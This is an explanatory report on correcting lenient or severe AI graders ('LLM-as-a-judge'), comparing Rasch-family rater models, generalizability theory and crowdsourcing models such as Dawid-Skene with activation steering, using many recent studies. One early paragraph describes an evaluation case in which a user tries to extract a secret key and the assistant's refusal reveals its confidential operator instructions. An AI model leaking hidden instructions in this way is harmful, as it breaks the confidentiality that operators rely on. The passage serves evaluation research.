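# Correcting lenient AI graders: statistical adjustment of scores compared with changing the model's activations

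## What is a lenient AI grader, and where can its leniency be corrected?

An AI grader is a language model that scores or compares pieces of work. Schools and universities are trying AI graders on exams and essays. AI developers use them to check the output of other models because there is far too much of it for people to read. Developers call this practice "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM means "large language model"). *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) is an early study of its strengths and biases.

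Many AI graders err in a consistent direction. A grader is lenient if it gives higher marks than a trusted human would, and severe if it gives lower ones. One way to correct this is to adjust the scores afterwards, using statistical models that researchers first built for human essay raters and crowd workers. Another is to change the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, while it grades. The two methods need different data and different access to the model, and which works better depends on the kind of error and what the scores are for.

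### From prompt to score

An AI grader is given a prompt containing instructions, the piece of work and usually a rubric, which describes what earns each mark. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) tested a short and a long prompt on school essays. The short prompt tells the model that it is an expert essay grader and asks for a whole number from 1 to 6. The long one adds the full rating form, which describes an essay at each level. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gave the grader the problem, the candidate's proof, a reference solution and a marking scheme, and the grader returned a grade from 0 to 7.

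Other graders return a verdict. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks a coding assistant to open a file and paste a secret key. The assistant refuses, but its refusal reveals a confidential instruction from its operator. Asked whether the assistant avoided quoting or paraphrasing its hidden instructions, the grader answers yes, citing the refusal to reveal secrets, while the human label is no.

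Graders can also pick the better of two pieces of work. In all of these formats, the model's output is usually partly random, so grading the same essay twice can give different results.

### Leniency against a human reference

An AI grader's severity is the average human score minus the average AI score on items that both have scored. A positive number means the grader is strict, and a negative number means it is lenient. Kucia and colleagues subtract the other way round, so their positive numbers mean leniency. In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System*, AlGhamdi (2026) had Anthropic's coding agent mark handwritten computer graphics exams out of 20. On the 20 exams that AlGhamdi also marked, the AI's total was on average 0.68 marks higher, a severity of −0.68.

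The human scores used as a reference also contain errors. AlGhamdi was the only human marker in that study. Two experts who graded the same Olympiad proofs for Ospanov and colleagues gave identical grades only 58% of the time, although their averages differed by 0.08 of a point. Human marks can be unreliable on single items but still good enough to correct an average.

AI graders can also be strict. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) tested 12 of them on 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, and 11 were stricter than the human graders. Strict graders need the same corrections with the sign reversed.

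### Four kinds of error

Very different patterns of error can have the same average. The marks below are invented and are out of 20. Essays B and D are much longer than the rest. Each of the last four columns contains only one kind of error.

| Essay | Human mark | Offset | Scale compression | Item-dependent error | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 7 | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| B (long) | 7 | 10 | 9 | 11 | 4 |
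| C | 10 | 13 | 10 | 10 | 11 |
| D (long) | 13 | 16 | 11 | 17 | 15 |
| E | 16 | 19 | 12 | 16 | 14 |
| Average | 10 | 13 | 10 | 11.6 | 10 |
| Correlation with human marks | | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.88 |

An offset is the same error on every piece of work, such as 3 marks too many. Scale compression gives weak work too many marks and strong work too few, so the marks bunch in the middle. Item-dependent error varies with features of the work, as when a grader adds 4 marks to anything long. Random noise has no pattern, so a second run would produce different scores.

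One equation covers all the columns. If *h* is the human mark and *x* is 1 for a long essay and 0 otherwise, then

AI mark = 10 + *c* + *b*(*h* − 10) + *g·x* + *e*

where *c* is the offset, *b* is the slope (1 for no compression, one third in the table), *g* is the reward for length and *e* is the noise. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, build a working correction on a similar form. In their model a hidden human quality score, multiplied by a slope, combines with the effects of recorded features such as length or tone.

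A high correlation with human scores is no evidence against leniency, as the bottom row of the table shows. Correlation uses only the distance of each mark from that grader's own average. Adding 3 to every AI mark also raises the AI's average by 3, so the distances and the correlation stay the same. Shrinking all the distances by the same factor doesn't change the correlation either, because the formula divides by the spread of the marks. The two graders with a correlation of 1.00 get nine out of ten marks wrong between them, while the noisy grader, whose average is exactly right, has the lowest correlation.

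Real graders behave this way too. AlGhamdi's AI marks correlated at 0.97 with the human ones despite the surplus of 0.68. Sunkavalli's 12 graders all had correlations between 0.47 and 0.56, though their severities spanned 219 points on a scale of 0 to 1,000. Yet correlation remains a common way to report agreement. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025), a synthesis of 65 studies, took correlations from 22 of them. For another 38 it used quadratic weighted kappa, an agreement statistic that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. An offset lowers kappa, but as Sunkavalli points out, kappa doesn't show the offset's size or direction.

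The evidence for compression is more mixed. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) cites a 2025 study of psychology essays in which the machine was more lenient than instructors on weak work and harsher on strong work. Sunkavalli's graders averaged 62 points above the human score on the weakest fifth of the Brazilian essays and 216 below it on the strongest fifth. Those figures are upper bounds, because essays with very low human marks include some that the human marked too low by accident, and any second grader would look generous on those. Sunkavalli therefore sorted English essays by one human rater's mark and compared the AI's scores with those of a second, independent rater. Compression remained in two of the four essay sets, was absent from one and was reversed in the last.

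Item-dependent error is well documented, though its size varies a lot by model. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) padded answers with a generic, harmless string and measured a verbosity bias of 0.547 in a very small model, Qwen3-1.7B, compared with roughly 0.13 in the stronger MiniMax models. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), LLM graders consistently scored essays with informal language or non-native phrasing below their human marks, which is a serious problem if the students are writing in a second language.

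Noise is the easiest of the four to remove, because it only requires averaging a grader's scores over several calls. In Sunkavalli's data, differences between repeated calls made up about 8% of the variance in scores. Differences in severity between graders made up about 17%, and averaging repeated calls doesn't reduce them.

### A grader that passes almost everything

When a grader gives a pass-or-fail verdict, leniency means passing bad work, and measuring it takes two numbers. Sensitivity, or the true positive rate, is the share of good items that the grader passes. Specificity, or the true negative rate, is the share of bad items that it fails. Their sum minus one is Youden's J, which is zero when the verdict gives no information about quality.

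Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), mostly at the National University of Singapore, measured both rates for 14 models in *Beyond Consensus*. Each model wrote feedback on 366 incorrect Python programs by high-school students, then judged the feedback from all 14 models, line by line, as valid or invalid. The graders saw the assignment, the student's program, a corrected version and the test results, and had to write an analysis before giving a verdict. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models.

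Most of the graders accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but typically caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5-Pro caught the largest share of the invalid feedback, 53.5%, but accepted the smallest share of the valid feedback, 83.8%. All 14 graders missed the same invalid items, about a quarter of the total (the paper gives both 26% and 29%), so no vote among the graders could have caught them.

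Overall accuracy hides this leniency because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. A grader with a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 25% has a J of only 0.21. Yet on 1,000 items with this share of invalid feedback, it would pass 888 of the 925 valid items and fail 19 of the 75 invalid ones, so it would be right about 91% of the time. A grader that passed everything would be right 92.5% of the time.

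Even here, the graders tended to be lenient but were not always so. The largest error by a single grader was 17.6 points, on the feedback from Qwen Coder Plus, and that grader was too strict. It judged 75.2% of the feedback valid, compared with 92.8% by human count.

The graders in that study date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones do better on some tasks. Peng and colleagues report balanced accuracy, the mean of sensitivity and specificity, of 94.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on research reports (a J of roughly 0.89) and 89.4% for GPT-5.4 on transcripts of coding agents (roughly 0.79). *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) reports that on MMMU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions with images, GPT-5.5 accepted 84% of correct answers and 40% of incorrect ones, for a J of 0.44. GPT-5.4 was strict on Peng and colleagues' coding transcripts but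 lenient on their research reports, so a severity figure from one kind of work may not apply to another.

### The average, the item and the ranking

Whether a correction succeeds depends on how the scores are used. A developer who wants to know what share of a model's answers are valid needs an accurate average over many answers. A student needs an accurate mark on one essay. Someone choosing a prize winner, or the better of two models, needs only an accurate ranking.

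The errors in the table affect these targets differently. The offset distorts the average and every individual mark but not the ranking. Compression also preserves the ranking, and it leaves the average unchanged here because the five essays centre on the middle of the scale. With a weaker class, it would make the average too high. The reward for length distorts all three targets.

A correction can therefore succeed on one target and fail on another. Subtracting the average error, 1.6, from every mark in the item-dependent column makes the average exactly right. But the marks for the three shorter essays, which were correct before, are now 1.6 too low. The marks for the two long essays are still 2.4 too high, and B still ranks above C.

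Sunkavalli found much the same with real essays. Subtracting each grader's offset, estimated from 100 human-scored essays, removed the average error, but the typical error on a single essay (root mean square) fell only from 191 points to 160. For one severe grader, Amazon's Nova Lite, the share of essays wrongly passed or failed at a 600-point pass mark dropped from 57% to 26%, which is still far too high for an exam.

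A lenient grader can still rank whole systems correctly, but less reliably. In the Singapore study, humans judged 86.5% of GPT-4's feedback and 93.1% of DeepSeek 2.5's to be valid. The grader with a J of 0.21 would pass about 93.2% and 94.6%, respectively. The order is the same, but the gap shrinks from 6.6 points to 1.4, so it would take many more items to distinguish it from chance.

### Where a repair can act

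An AI grader's leniency can be corrected in the prompt, the model's activations, its weights or the finished scores. This report compares correcting the activations with correcting the finished scores, and uses prompting and fine-tuning only as baselines.

Changing the prompt is easy, but its effect is hard to predict. When Kucia and colleagues replaced the short prompt with the full rating form, the Llama 3.1 70B model's average error on one essay collection went from −0.39 to −0.05 on the six-point scale, nearly eliminating its strictness. On another collection, with six traits to score, a similar change made the model stricter, moving its average error from −0.66 to −0.83.

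The weights are the numbers a network learned in training, and they stay the same from one essay to the next. Fine-tuning changes them by training the network further on human-marked examples. Maia Polo and colleagues note that fine-tuning is often impractical when human labels are scarce, and can be impossible when users can reach the model only through a company's programming interface.

Activations are the numbers that the network computes as it turns the text into an answer. The model splits the essay into short pieces, turns each piece into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through many layers, each of which uses the weights to compute new lists. Unlike the weights, the activations differ from essay to essay. A probe is a small model that predicts something from the activations without changing them. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that an engineer adds to the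 activations at run time to shift the model's behaviour. Both require access to the network's internals, which commercial interfaces do not normally provide.

Post-hoc correction, which adjusts the finished scores, needs no such access. It usually needs an anchor set, meaning items that both trusted humans and the AI grader have scored. Jain and colleagues' remedy, a regression that estimates each grader's two rates, is a post-hoc correction.

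A correction that uses only the score and always keeps higher scores above lower ones cannot put B back below C in the table. To do that, it must also account for the essay's length, as Maia Polo and colleagues' model can, and someone must first suspect that length affects the score. A change to the activations acts before the grader produces a score, so it could in principle stop the grader from rewarding length in the first place.

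## How do essay-scoring models separate a rater's severity from the quality of the work?

Subtracting the average AI score from the average human score measures severity only if the AI and the humans marked the same essays. In most exams each rater marks a different pile, and a low average can mean a strict rater or a weak pile. The Council of Europe's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009), a guide by Thomas Eckes, gives an example from a foreign-language writing test with four levels. Raters 10 and 14 gave almost the same average mark, 3.48 and 3.45, but Rater 14 was far stricter and happened to get better essays. Eckes estimates that a candidate of average proficiency would get 3.94 from Rater 10 and only 3.15 from Rater 14.

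Eckes got those estimates from the many-facet Rasch model, the standard tool for this problem in educational testing. It estimates the quality of the work and the severity of the raters together.

### The many-facet Rasch model

In 1960 the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published a model that predicts whether someone will answer a test question correctly from two numbers, the person's ability and the question's difficulty. Linacre (1989), in *Many-faceted Rasch measurement*, a thesis at the University of Chicago, extended it to further influences, or "facets", such as the rater. For marks on a scale, the model is

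log(*P*ₖ / *P*ₖ₋₁) = *θ* − *α* − *δ* − *τ*ₖ

where *P*ₖ is the probability that the rater gives a score of *k* and *P*ₖ₋₁ is the probability of the score just below it. Their ratio is the odds of the higher score over the lower one. The terms on the right are:

- *θ*, the quality of the work (or, in many exams, the ability of the student who wrote it)
- *α*, the severity of the rater
- *δ*, the difficulty of the criterion, since high marks for grammar may be harder to get than high marks for ideas
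- *τ*ₖ, the threshold for score *k*, which is higher if raters are reluctant to go from *k* − 1 to *k*

All four are in logits, the units of log-odds, so the model can simply add and subtract them.

Suppose a piece of work has a quality of 1.0 and is marked pass or fail, with the criterion difficulty and the threshold both at zero. For a lenient rater with a severity of −0.5, the log-odds of a pass are 1.0 + 0.5 = 1.5, a probability of 0.82. For a strict rater with a severity of +0.5, the log-odds are 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5, a probability of 0.62.

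The same two raters might use a scale from 0 to 3 with thresholds at −1.5, 0 and 1.5. The lenient rater would give this work the top mark 45% of the time, with an average score of 2.34. The strict rater would give it the top mark 18% of the time, with an average score of 1.80.

The effect of one logit of severity on marks depends on the quality of the work. If the quality were 4.0 instead of 1.0, the two raters would pass the work 99% and 97% of the time. Severity has the largest effect near the borderline and little effect on work that almost all raters pass or almost all fail.

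This version of the model gives all raters the same thresholds. *A Facets Model for Judgmental Scoring* (Linacre, Wright and Lunz, 1990) also describes a version in which each rater has their own. Separate thresholds let the model represent scale compression, because a rater whose thresholds are far apart gives scores outside the middle of the scale only to very good or very bad work.

### Estimating severity from shared essays

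The model can separate severity from quality because quality cancels out when two raters mark the same essay. Suppose the lenient and strict raters above both mark a large batch, and we compare only the essays on which they disagree. For an essay of quality 1.0, the chance that the lenient rater passes it and the strict one fails it is 0.82 × 0.38, or about 0.31. The chance of the reverse is 0.18 × 0.62, or about 0.11. The first is 2.72 times the second, and the natural logarithm of 2.72 is 1, which is the difference in severity.

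The ratio equals *e* raised to the power of one rater's severity minus the other's. It doesn't depend on *θ*, the quality of the work, so the difference in severity can be estimated without knowing how good the essays were. For example, if the lenient rater passed 73 of every 100 disputed essays, the raters are about one logit apart.

Linacre's program, Facets, does this for all raters and criteria at once by searching for the values that make the observed marks most probable. Raters do not all have to mark the same essays, as long as shared essays link them directly or through other raters. The estimates show only how severe raters are relative to one another, so the analyst has to choose a zero point. Eckes set the average rater's severity to zero.

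Linacre and colleagues applied the model to an exam for histotechnologists, who prepare tissue for the microscope. Fifteen trained judges scored 287 candidates on 15 tasks, rating each task from 0 to 3. Three judges split each candidate's tasks, five apiece, and the combination of judges varied between candidates. The judges' severities ranged from −0.35 to 0.51 logits, a much wider spread than chance would produce.

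One candidate had a raw total of 25 out of 45 and another had 33, so a pass mark of 30 would have failed the first and passed the second. After adjusting for their judges' severity, the model estimated the first at 0.43 logits and the second at 0.41. The standard error for the first was 0.27, so the difference is too small to show that the first candidate was better. The adjusted measures also give no evidence that the second was better, despite an eight-point lead in raw totals.

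The precision of a severity estimate depends mainly on how many ratings it is based on. In Eckes's data, the standard error was 0.15 logits for a rater with 204 ratings and 0.30 logits for one with 60.

### What the fit statistics check

The model assumes that a rater marks everything with the same severity. Fit statistics measure how well each rater's marks match that assumption. For every mark, the software subtracts the model's predicted score, squares the difference and divides by the predicted variance. Outfit is the plain average of these values. Infit is a weighted average in which surprising marks on very strong or very weak work count for less.

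Both should be close to 1. A higher value means the rater is more erratic than the model predicts, and a lower one means the marks are too predictable. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) uses the conventional limits of 0.5 and 1.5.

A rater who is equally harsh to everyone fits the model well, so good fit is not evidence of a fair standard. All 18 of Eckes's raters were within those limits, with fit values from 0.74 to 1.43. Yet despite extensive training, their severities spanned 4.64 logits, nearly a third of the spread in the candidates' proficiency.

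Unusually, AI graders can fail the check because their marks are much too predictable, as they were in Sunkavalli's study of Brazilian essays, where infit ranged from 0.11 to 0.78. Each AI model gave five sub-scores in a single response, for competencies such as grammar and argument, and these were more alike than the statistical model predicts. Testing specialists call this a halo effect, in which a general impression of the essay influences every sub-score. When Sunkavalli asked six of the cheaper AI models for each sub-score in a separate call, a measure of halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16.

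Sunkavalli therefore treated the Rasch model as only a description of the data and checked the severity results against simple averages, which put the graders in the same order. This check was possible because every AI grader had marked every essay, which is usually too expensive with human raters. When the data are this complete, the Rasch model adds little to a table of averages. It is much more useful when raters have marked different essays, as in Eckes's exam.

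### When several raters mark the same essay

The standard Rasch model wrongly treats repeated ratings of an essay as independent evidence of the student's ability. The raters are all marking the same piece of work, so if the student had a bad day, ten raters will see the same bad essay.

Patz, Junker and colleagues (2002), in *The Hierarchical Rater Model for Rated Test Items*, point out that the standard model appears to measure a student's ability with unlimited precision if enough raters mark the same work. Suppose, for example, that the quality of a student's essays varies around their true ability with a variance of 1, and that raters' marks vary around an essay's quality with a variance of 1. One rater's mark on one essay then measures ability with an error variance of 2. If twelve raters mark that essay, the error variance falls to 1 + 1/12, or about 1.08, and adding more raters can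 never bring it below 1. An analyst who treats the 12 ratings as independent would wrongly calculate an error variance of 2/12, or about 0.17.

The hierarchical rater model fixes this with an extra step. First, the student's ability and the difficulty of the task determine an "ideal rating", the score that a perfectly consistent and unbiased rater would give. Then each rater produces a mark near the ideal rating. Two numbers describe the rater: *φ*, the bias, and *ψ*, the inconsistency. The probability of a mark *k* when the ideal rating is *ξ* is proportional to

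exp(−(*k* − *ξ* − *φ*)² / 2*ψ*²)

Here a positive *φ* means the rater is lenient, whereas a positive severity in the Rasch model means the rater is harsh. On a scale from 0 to 4, a rater with a bias (*φ*) of 0.6 and an inconsistency of 0.5 gives work that deserves a 2 a score of 3 about 59% of the time and a score of 2 about 39% of the time.

Patz and colleagues tested both models on simulated marks from three raters for 500 students. The true variance in ability was 4. The Rasch model estimated it at 3.32, with a 95% interval of 2.82 to 3.89, which excludes the true value. The hierarchical model estimated it at 4.25, with a wider interval of 3.12 to 5.40, which includes the true value. They had generated the data from the hierarchical model, so it was bound to do well. The test shows how ignoring the dependence affects estimates when that dependence exists. In another simulation, Song, LeBeau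 and Lee (2022) found that rater effects made estimates of ability substantially less accurate, and that a second rating of each answer reduced this loss of accuracy.

Part of this problem disappears if the only goal is to score one essay and the student's general ability doesn't matter. But it is easy to make a similar mistake with AI graders by counting ten calls to one model as ten raters. *Brief Explanation of the theory behind Many-Facets Rasch Measurement (MFRM)*, in Winsteps' documentation for Facets, says that the Rasch model treats each rater as an independent expert and not as a "scoring machine". Sunkavalli had three scores from each grader for each essay and used only the first when calculating fit.

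### Splitting the variance in scores

Generalizability theory, which dates to 1972 work by Lee Cronbach and colleagues, uses marks directly instead of log-odds. It estimates how much of the variance in marks comes from each source, such as essays, raters and repetitions, then uses those estimates to predict how reliable the marks would be with more raters or more essays. Reliability is expressed as a coefficient between 0 and 1, the share of variance that reflects real differences between the people or essays being compared.

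Song, Lee and Jiao (2025), in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, applied generalizability theory to 120 essays by 30 American college students learning Chinese. Two experienced human raters and seven AI graders, including versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, scored every essay. The human scores were more reliable overall, though the AI graders were reasonably consistent in some conditions, particularly when students had to tell a story from four pictures. With only two human raters, the comparison is uncertain. The AI graders were stricter on average than the human raters. Combining human and AI scores improved reliability.

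Sunkavalli's data allow a finer breakdown, because 12 AI graders each scored 977 Brazilian essays three times.

| Source of variance | Share | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Essay | 56.7% | Differences between essays on the same topic that the graders agree on |
| Topic | 3.5% | Essays on some topics score higher |
| Grader | 16.7% | Some graders are stricter than others |
| Grader and topic | 1.0% | Some graders are stricter on certain topics |
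| Grader and essay | 14.3% | Graders disagree about particular essays, beyond their general severity |
| Repetition | 7.8% | The same grader gives the same essay a different score |

Given these variances, picking one of these graders at random and calling it once gives a coefficient of about 0.59 for comparing essays on the same topic. Calling the same grader an unlimited number of times raises the coefficient only to 0.64, because severity and disagreements about particular essays remain. Calling 12 graders once each raises it to 0.94.

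A coefficient of 0.94 means that a second panel of 12 similar models would give nearly the same scores. The scores could still be wrong, because the coefficient doesn't reflect errors that the whole panel shares. The 12 graders' average was about 88 points below the human reference on the 1,000-point scale.

### The audit of 12 AI graders

The Brazilian essays were part of a larger audit, which Sunkavalli published in August 2026. It covered 977 essays in Portuguese and 1,400 in English, 2,377 in total, and used 12 models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen. Claude Sonnet 4 became unavailable before the English essays were scored, so the other 11 models scored those. Sunkavalli pre-registered the hypotheses and main analyses before collecting data. The audit took about 110,000 calls and cost about $460.

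Llama 3.3 70B was the most lenient grader, scoring the Brazilian essays 30 points above the human reference on average. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the strictest, averaging 189 points below it. Yet their correlations with the human scores were almost the same, at 0.50 for Llama and 0.53 for Claude.

Severity also depended on the prompt. When Sunkavalli reworded the rubrics, the graders' order from lenient to strict stayed nearly the same for the Portuguese rubric (a rank correlation of 0.89) but changed much more for the English one (0.56). A severity estimate therefore applies to the combination of a model and its instructions.

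Two trained human raters scored each English essay. Within each of the four essay sets, the two human raters' averages differed by 0.7% to 1.0% of the score range, while the 11 AI graders were spread over 15% to 33% of it. Because a panel of 11 tends to have a wider range than a pair, Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations, and the AI graders' were still 8 to 15 times larger.

But trained humans do not always agree that closely. Eckes's 18 raters would have given the same average candidate scores from 3.00 to 4.23, a spread of about 40% of the range of a four-level scale. In Sunkavalli's data, the AI graders differed from one another much more than the human pairs did, but human raters elsewhere have differed at least as much as those AI graders.

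Nine of the 12 graders needed only one call to reach a self-consistency of 0.80, and the other three needed two. Much of the inconsistency came from the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. Sunkavalli used 0.7, but at zero, one model gave the same scores every time.

Averaging three calls did not make the AI graders as accurate as people. Sunkavalli compared their error with the typical difference (root mean square) between the two human raters of the same essay. The best AI grader did slightly better than this benchmark on one set of English essays, with an error of 2.63 points against 2.74. It did worse on the other three sets, and on one of them its error was nearly double the benchmark, at 3.54 points against 1.88.

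Sunkavalli had also expected that correcting for severity would change which graders agree best with humans. To test this, the study estimated each grader's offsets on half of the Brazilian essays, subtracted them from its scores on the other half, and ranked the graders by weighted kappa before and after. Sixteen pairs swapped places, but the largest swap was only 0.029. Random corrections could produce swaps of up to 0.107, so the observed swaps could be due to chance. The test could have missed any reversal smaller than about 0.11, more than half the range of kappa in the panel (0.18 to 0.38).

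### Putting AI and human raters on the same scale

Several studies from 2026 fit Rasch models to AI and human ratings of the same material. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) used 50,070 social media comments that 11,143 people had rated for hatefulness using ten questions. They fixed the hatefulness of each comment and the difficulty of each question at the values estimated from human ratings, then estimated only the severities and thresholds of nine AI models. This puts the AI models on the scale defined by the human ratings.

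All nine models had a lower severity than the median human. In the equation, a rater with low severity gives high scores easily, and a high score here means "more hateful", so the models called comments hateful more readily than most people did. In a wider set of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to have higher severities (a correlation of 0.52).

However, a single severity value per model left out a lot of variation. Sachdeva and Boudol added a term for each combination of model and question, and 30 of the 90 terms were statistically significant. All nine models were especially likely to answer yes to the overall question about hate speech, but they were generally less likely than expected to answer yes to the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide. Reversing the order of the questions made four of the models significantly stricter. All nine models were also more likely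 to rate comments targeting Muslims as hateful than their overall severity predicted, and most were less likely than predicted to do so for comments targeting gay people.

Opposite errors can cancel out in a total score. In *Judging the Judges*, a conference paper from April 2026, a language model scoring school writing was about as severe overall as a human expert, but it was more lenient on the development of ideas and stricter on language conventions. A correction based on total scores would have changed almost nothing, even though a student with good ideas and poor spelling would get different sub-scores from the two raters.

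Cong and colleagues compared human and AI ratings after accounting for severity. They fitted separate Rasch models to the scores from eight human raters and from 17 small open-weight language models, all for the same 1,600 news summaries. The human and AI estimates of quality had a correlation of 0.37. For each summary and criterion, they also measured how far the ratings were from the Rasch model's predictions, as a sign of how hard that case was to judge. The correlation between humans and AI on this measure was only 0.15.

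Weak models partly explain the low agreement on quality. With only the three expert humans and the seven largest AI models, the rank correlation rose to 0.69 for quality but was still 0.09 for difficulty. The low correlation for difficulty is probably partly noise, since an average over three people's errors is a rough measure. But difficulty also differed clearly by criterion. The AI models had more trouble checking whether a summary was consistent with its source, and the humans had more trouble judging its coherence. Correcting for severity does not fix disagreements of this kind.

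### Rater effects in the human labels

All of these comparisons depend on human scores, and human raters differ in severity too. If the people who mark the reference essays are lenient, a fair AI grader will look strict. Sunkavalli could not check for this in the Brazilian data because they include only one human score per essay and do not identify the rater.

*Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) applied the Rasch model to human raters instead. It used ratings from OpenAI, which had collected them to compare ways of summarising news articles. Fifteen trained raters had scored summaries from 19 sources, most of them language models, on four seven-point scales. When two people rated the same summary, their agreement was modest, with weighted kappas between 0.31 and 0.50. Three raters were consistently lenient and three were mostly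 severe. One of the severe raters, Rater 10, also kept to the middle of the scale.

Adjusting for the raters changed the ranking. By raw averages, the best language model was T5, which was trained on example summaries, and a model trained with human feedback came third. After the adjustment, two models trained with human feedback ranked above all the other models and the summaries written by people.

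The evidence for differences between the raters is stronger than the evidence for the new ranking. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on, so lenient and severe raters should have affected the 19 sources about equally. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish also had to fit a separate model for each source, because the data could not support a joint one. Each model has its own zero, so comparing quality estimates between models is risky. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish describe their results as a proof of concept.

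## How do crowdsourcing models estimate graders' error rates without an answer key?

Human reference marks contain rater effects of their own, and often there are no reference marks at all. Dawid and Skene's *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979) showed how to estimate each grader's error rates without them, by comparing the graders with one another. The paper dealt with patient records, which contain mistakes that nobody can check against a known truth. Researchers later used the method to correct labels from online crowd workers, and now use it to combine the verdicts of AI graders.

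### The Dawid-Skene model

The Rasch model works with marks on a scale. The Dawid-Skene model works with categories, such as pass and fail. The user's guide for the statistics software Stan, in Stan's *Data coding and diagnostic accuracy models*, gives a clear description. Each item has a hidden true class, such as good or bad, and each class makes up some share of all items. Each grader has a table with the probability of every verdict for every true class. This is the table for a lenient grader:

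| True class | Grader passes it | Grader fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Bad | 0.40 | 0.60 |

With two classes, the table has only two separate numbers, the sensitivity (0.95) and the specificity (0.60). The model assumes that these rates are the same for every item in a class and that graders err independently within each class. If one grader has wrongly passed a bad item, the others are no more likely to pass it than they are to pass any other bad item.

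Suppose three graders all have this table, half of all items are good, and the votes on one item are pass, pass, fail. If the item is good, the probability of those votes is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.05, or 0.045. If it is bad, the probability is 0.40 × 0.40 × 0.60, or 0.096. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the item is good is 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.096), or 0.32, so it is probably bad even though two of the three graders passed it.

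The estimate goes against the majority because a fail from a lenient grader is much stronger evidence than a pass. Each pass multiplies the odds that the item is good by 0.95/0.40, or about 2.4, while a fail divides them by 0.60/0.05, or 12. Three passes would raise the probability to 0.93. The result also depends on the share of good items. If 80% of items were good, the original votes would give a probability of 0.65, in agreement with the majority.

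*Learning From Crowds* (Raykar, Yu and colleagues, 2010) shows that, for pass-or-fail verdicts, this calculation is a weighted vote. A grader's weight is the log-odds of its sensitivity plus the log-odds of its specificity. The weight is zero when Youden's J is zero, so an uninformative grader has no influence. The three graders above have equal weights, but because they are lenient, an item needs three passes rather than two.

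### Estimating error rates and classes in turn

So far the error rates were given. Without an answer key, we know neither the error rates nor the true classes, though either would let us work out the other. The expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm alternates between them:

1. Guess the classes. Raykar and colleagues start from the share of votes, so an item that two of three graders passed counts as two-thirds good.
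2. Estimate the error rates. A grader's sensitivity is the number of good items it passed divided by the number of good items, with every item counted according to its probability. The specificity and the share of good items come from the same kind of count.
3. Recompute the probability that each item is good, using the new rates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

In step 2, the item with a 0.32 probability of being good counts as 0.32 of a good item and 0.68 of a bad one. For the grader that failed it, this adds 0.68 to its correct fails and 0.32 to its mistaken ones.

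If the three graders mark a very large batch in which half the items are good, 46% of the items will get three passes, 21% will get two, 22% will get one and 11% will get none. The first round starts from vote shares and gives estimates of 0.86 for sensitivity, 0.71 for specificity and 67.5% for the share of good items. By the third round, the estimates are 0.88, 0.70 and 65%. They reach the true values of 0.95, 0.60 and 50% only after many more rounds, which fits Dawid and Skene's description of the algorithm as "slow but sure".

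Crowdsourcing models estimate error rates from how often the graders agree. Here, each of the three graders passes 67.5% of the items. If all items were alike and the graders voted independently, all three would pass 31% of the items and all three would fail 3%. The actual figures are 46% and 11%. In the model, the graders agree more often because there are two kinds of items, which they can partly tell apart.

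The algorithm can settle on a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall, so Raykar and colleagues suggest running it from several starting points. The model would also fit the votes equally well if the inferred "good" and "bad" labels were swapped and the error rates changed to match, so analysts start from the majority vote or, as the Stan guide suggests, use a prior that favours graders who do better than chance.

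### Item difficulty, careless workers and features of the work

In the Dawid-Skene model, all good items are equally easy to recognise. The GLAD model, from *Whose Vote Should Count More* (Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, 2009), gives each item its own easiness value. The log-odds that a grader is right equal the grader's ability multiplied by the item's easiness. A grader with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time on an item with an easiness of 1, and 62% of the time on an item with an easiness of 0.25.

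In a simulation where half the images were hard and half were easy, GLAD mislabelled 4.5% of them, compared with 8.4% for Dawid-Skene and 11.2% for majority vote. GLAD is designed to model exactly these differences in difficulty. In a test on 160 real photographs, crowd workers judged whether each smile showed genuine enjoyment. GLAD's labels matched those of certified experts for 78.1% of the photographs, compared with 71.9% for majority vote.

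GLAD is a poor fit for lenient graders because it models a grader as equally likely to be right on good and bad items of the same difficulty. It therefore cannot represent a grader that recognises good work but also passes bad work.

*Learning Whom to Trust with MACE* (Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2013) presents a model for careless crowd workers, who answer quickly to earn more. The model assumes that, for each item, a worker either gives the true answer or ignores the item and answers from habit, for example by always choosing the first option. It estimates each worker's habit and how often they give the true answer.

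With pass-or-fail verdicts, the share of items on which the grader gives the true answer equals Youden's J. A grader that gave the true answer on 25% of items and passed all the others would have a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0.25. The typical AI grader in the Singapore study of feedback on Python programs had rates close to these, so MACE can describe extreme leniency well.

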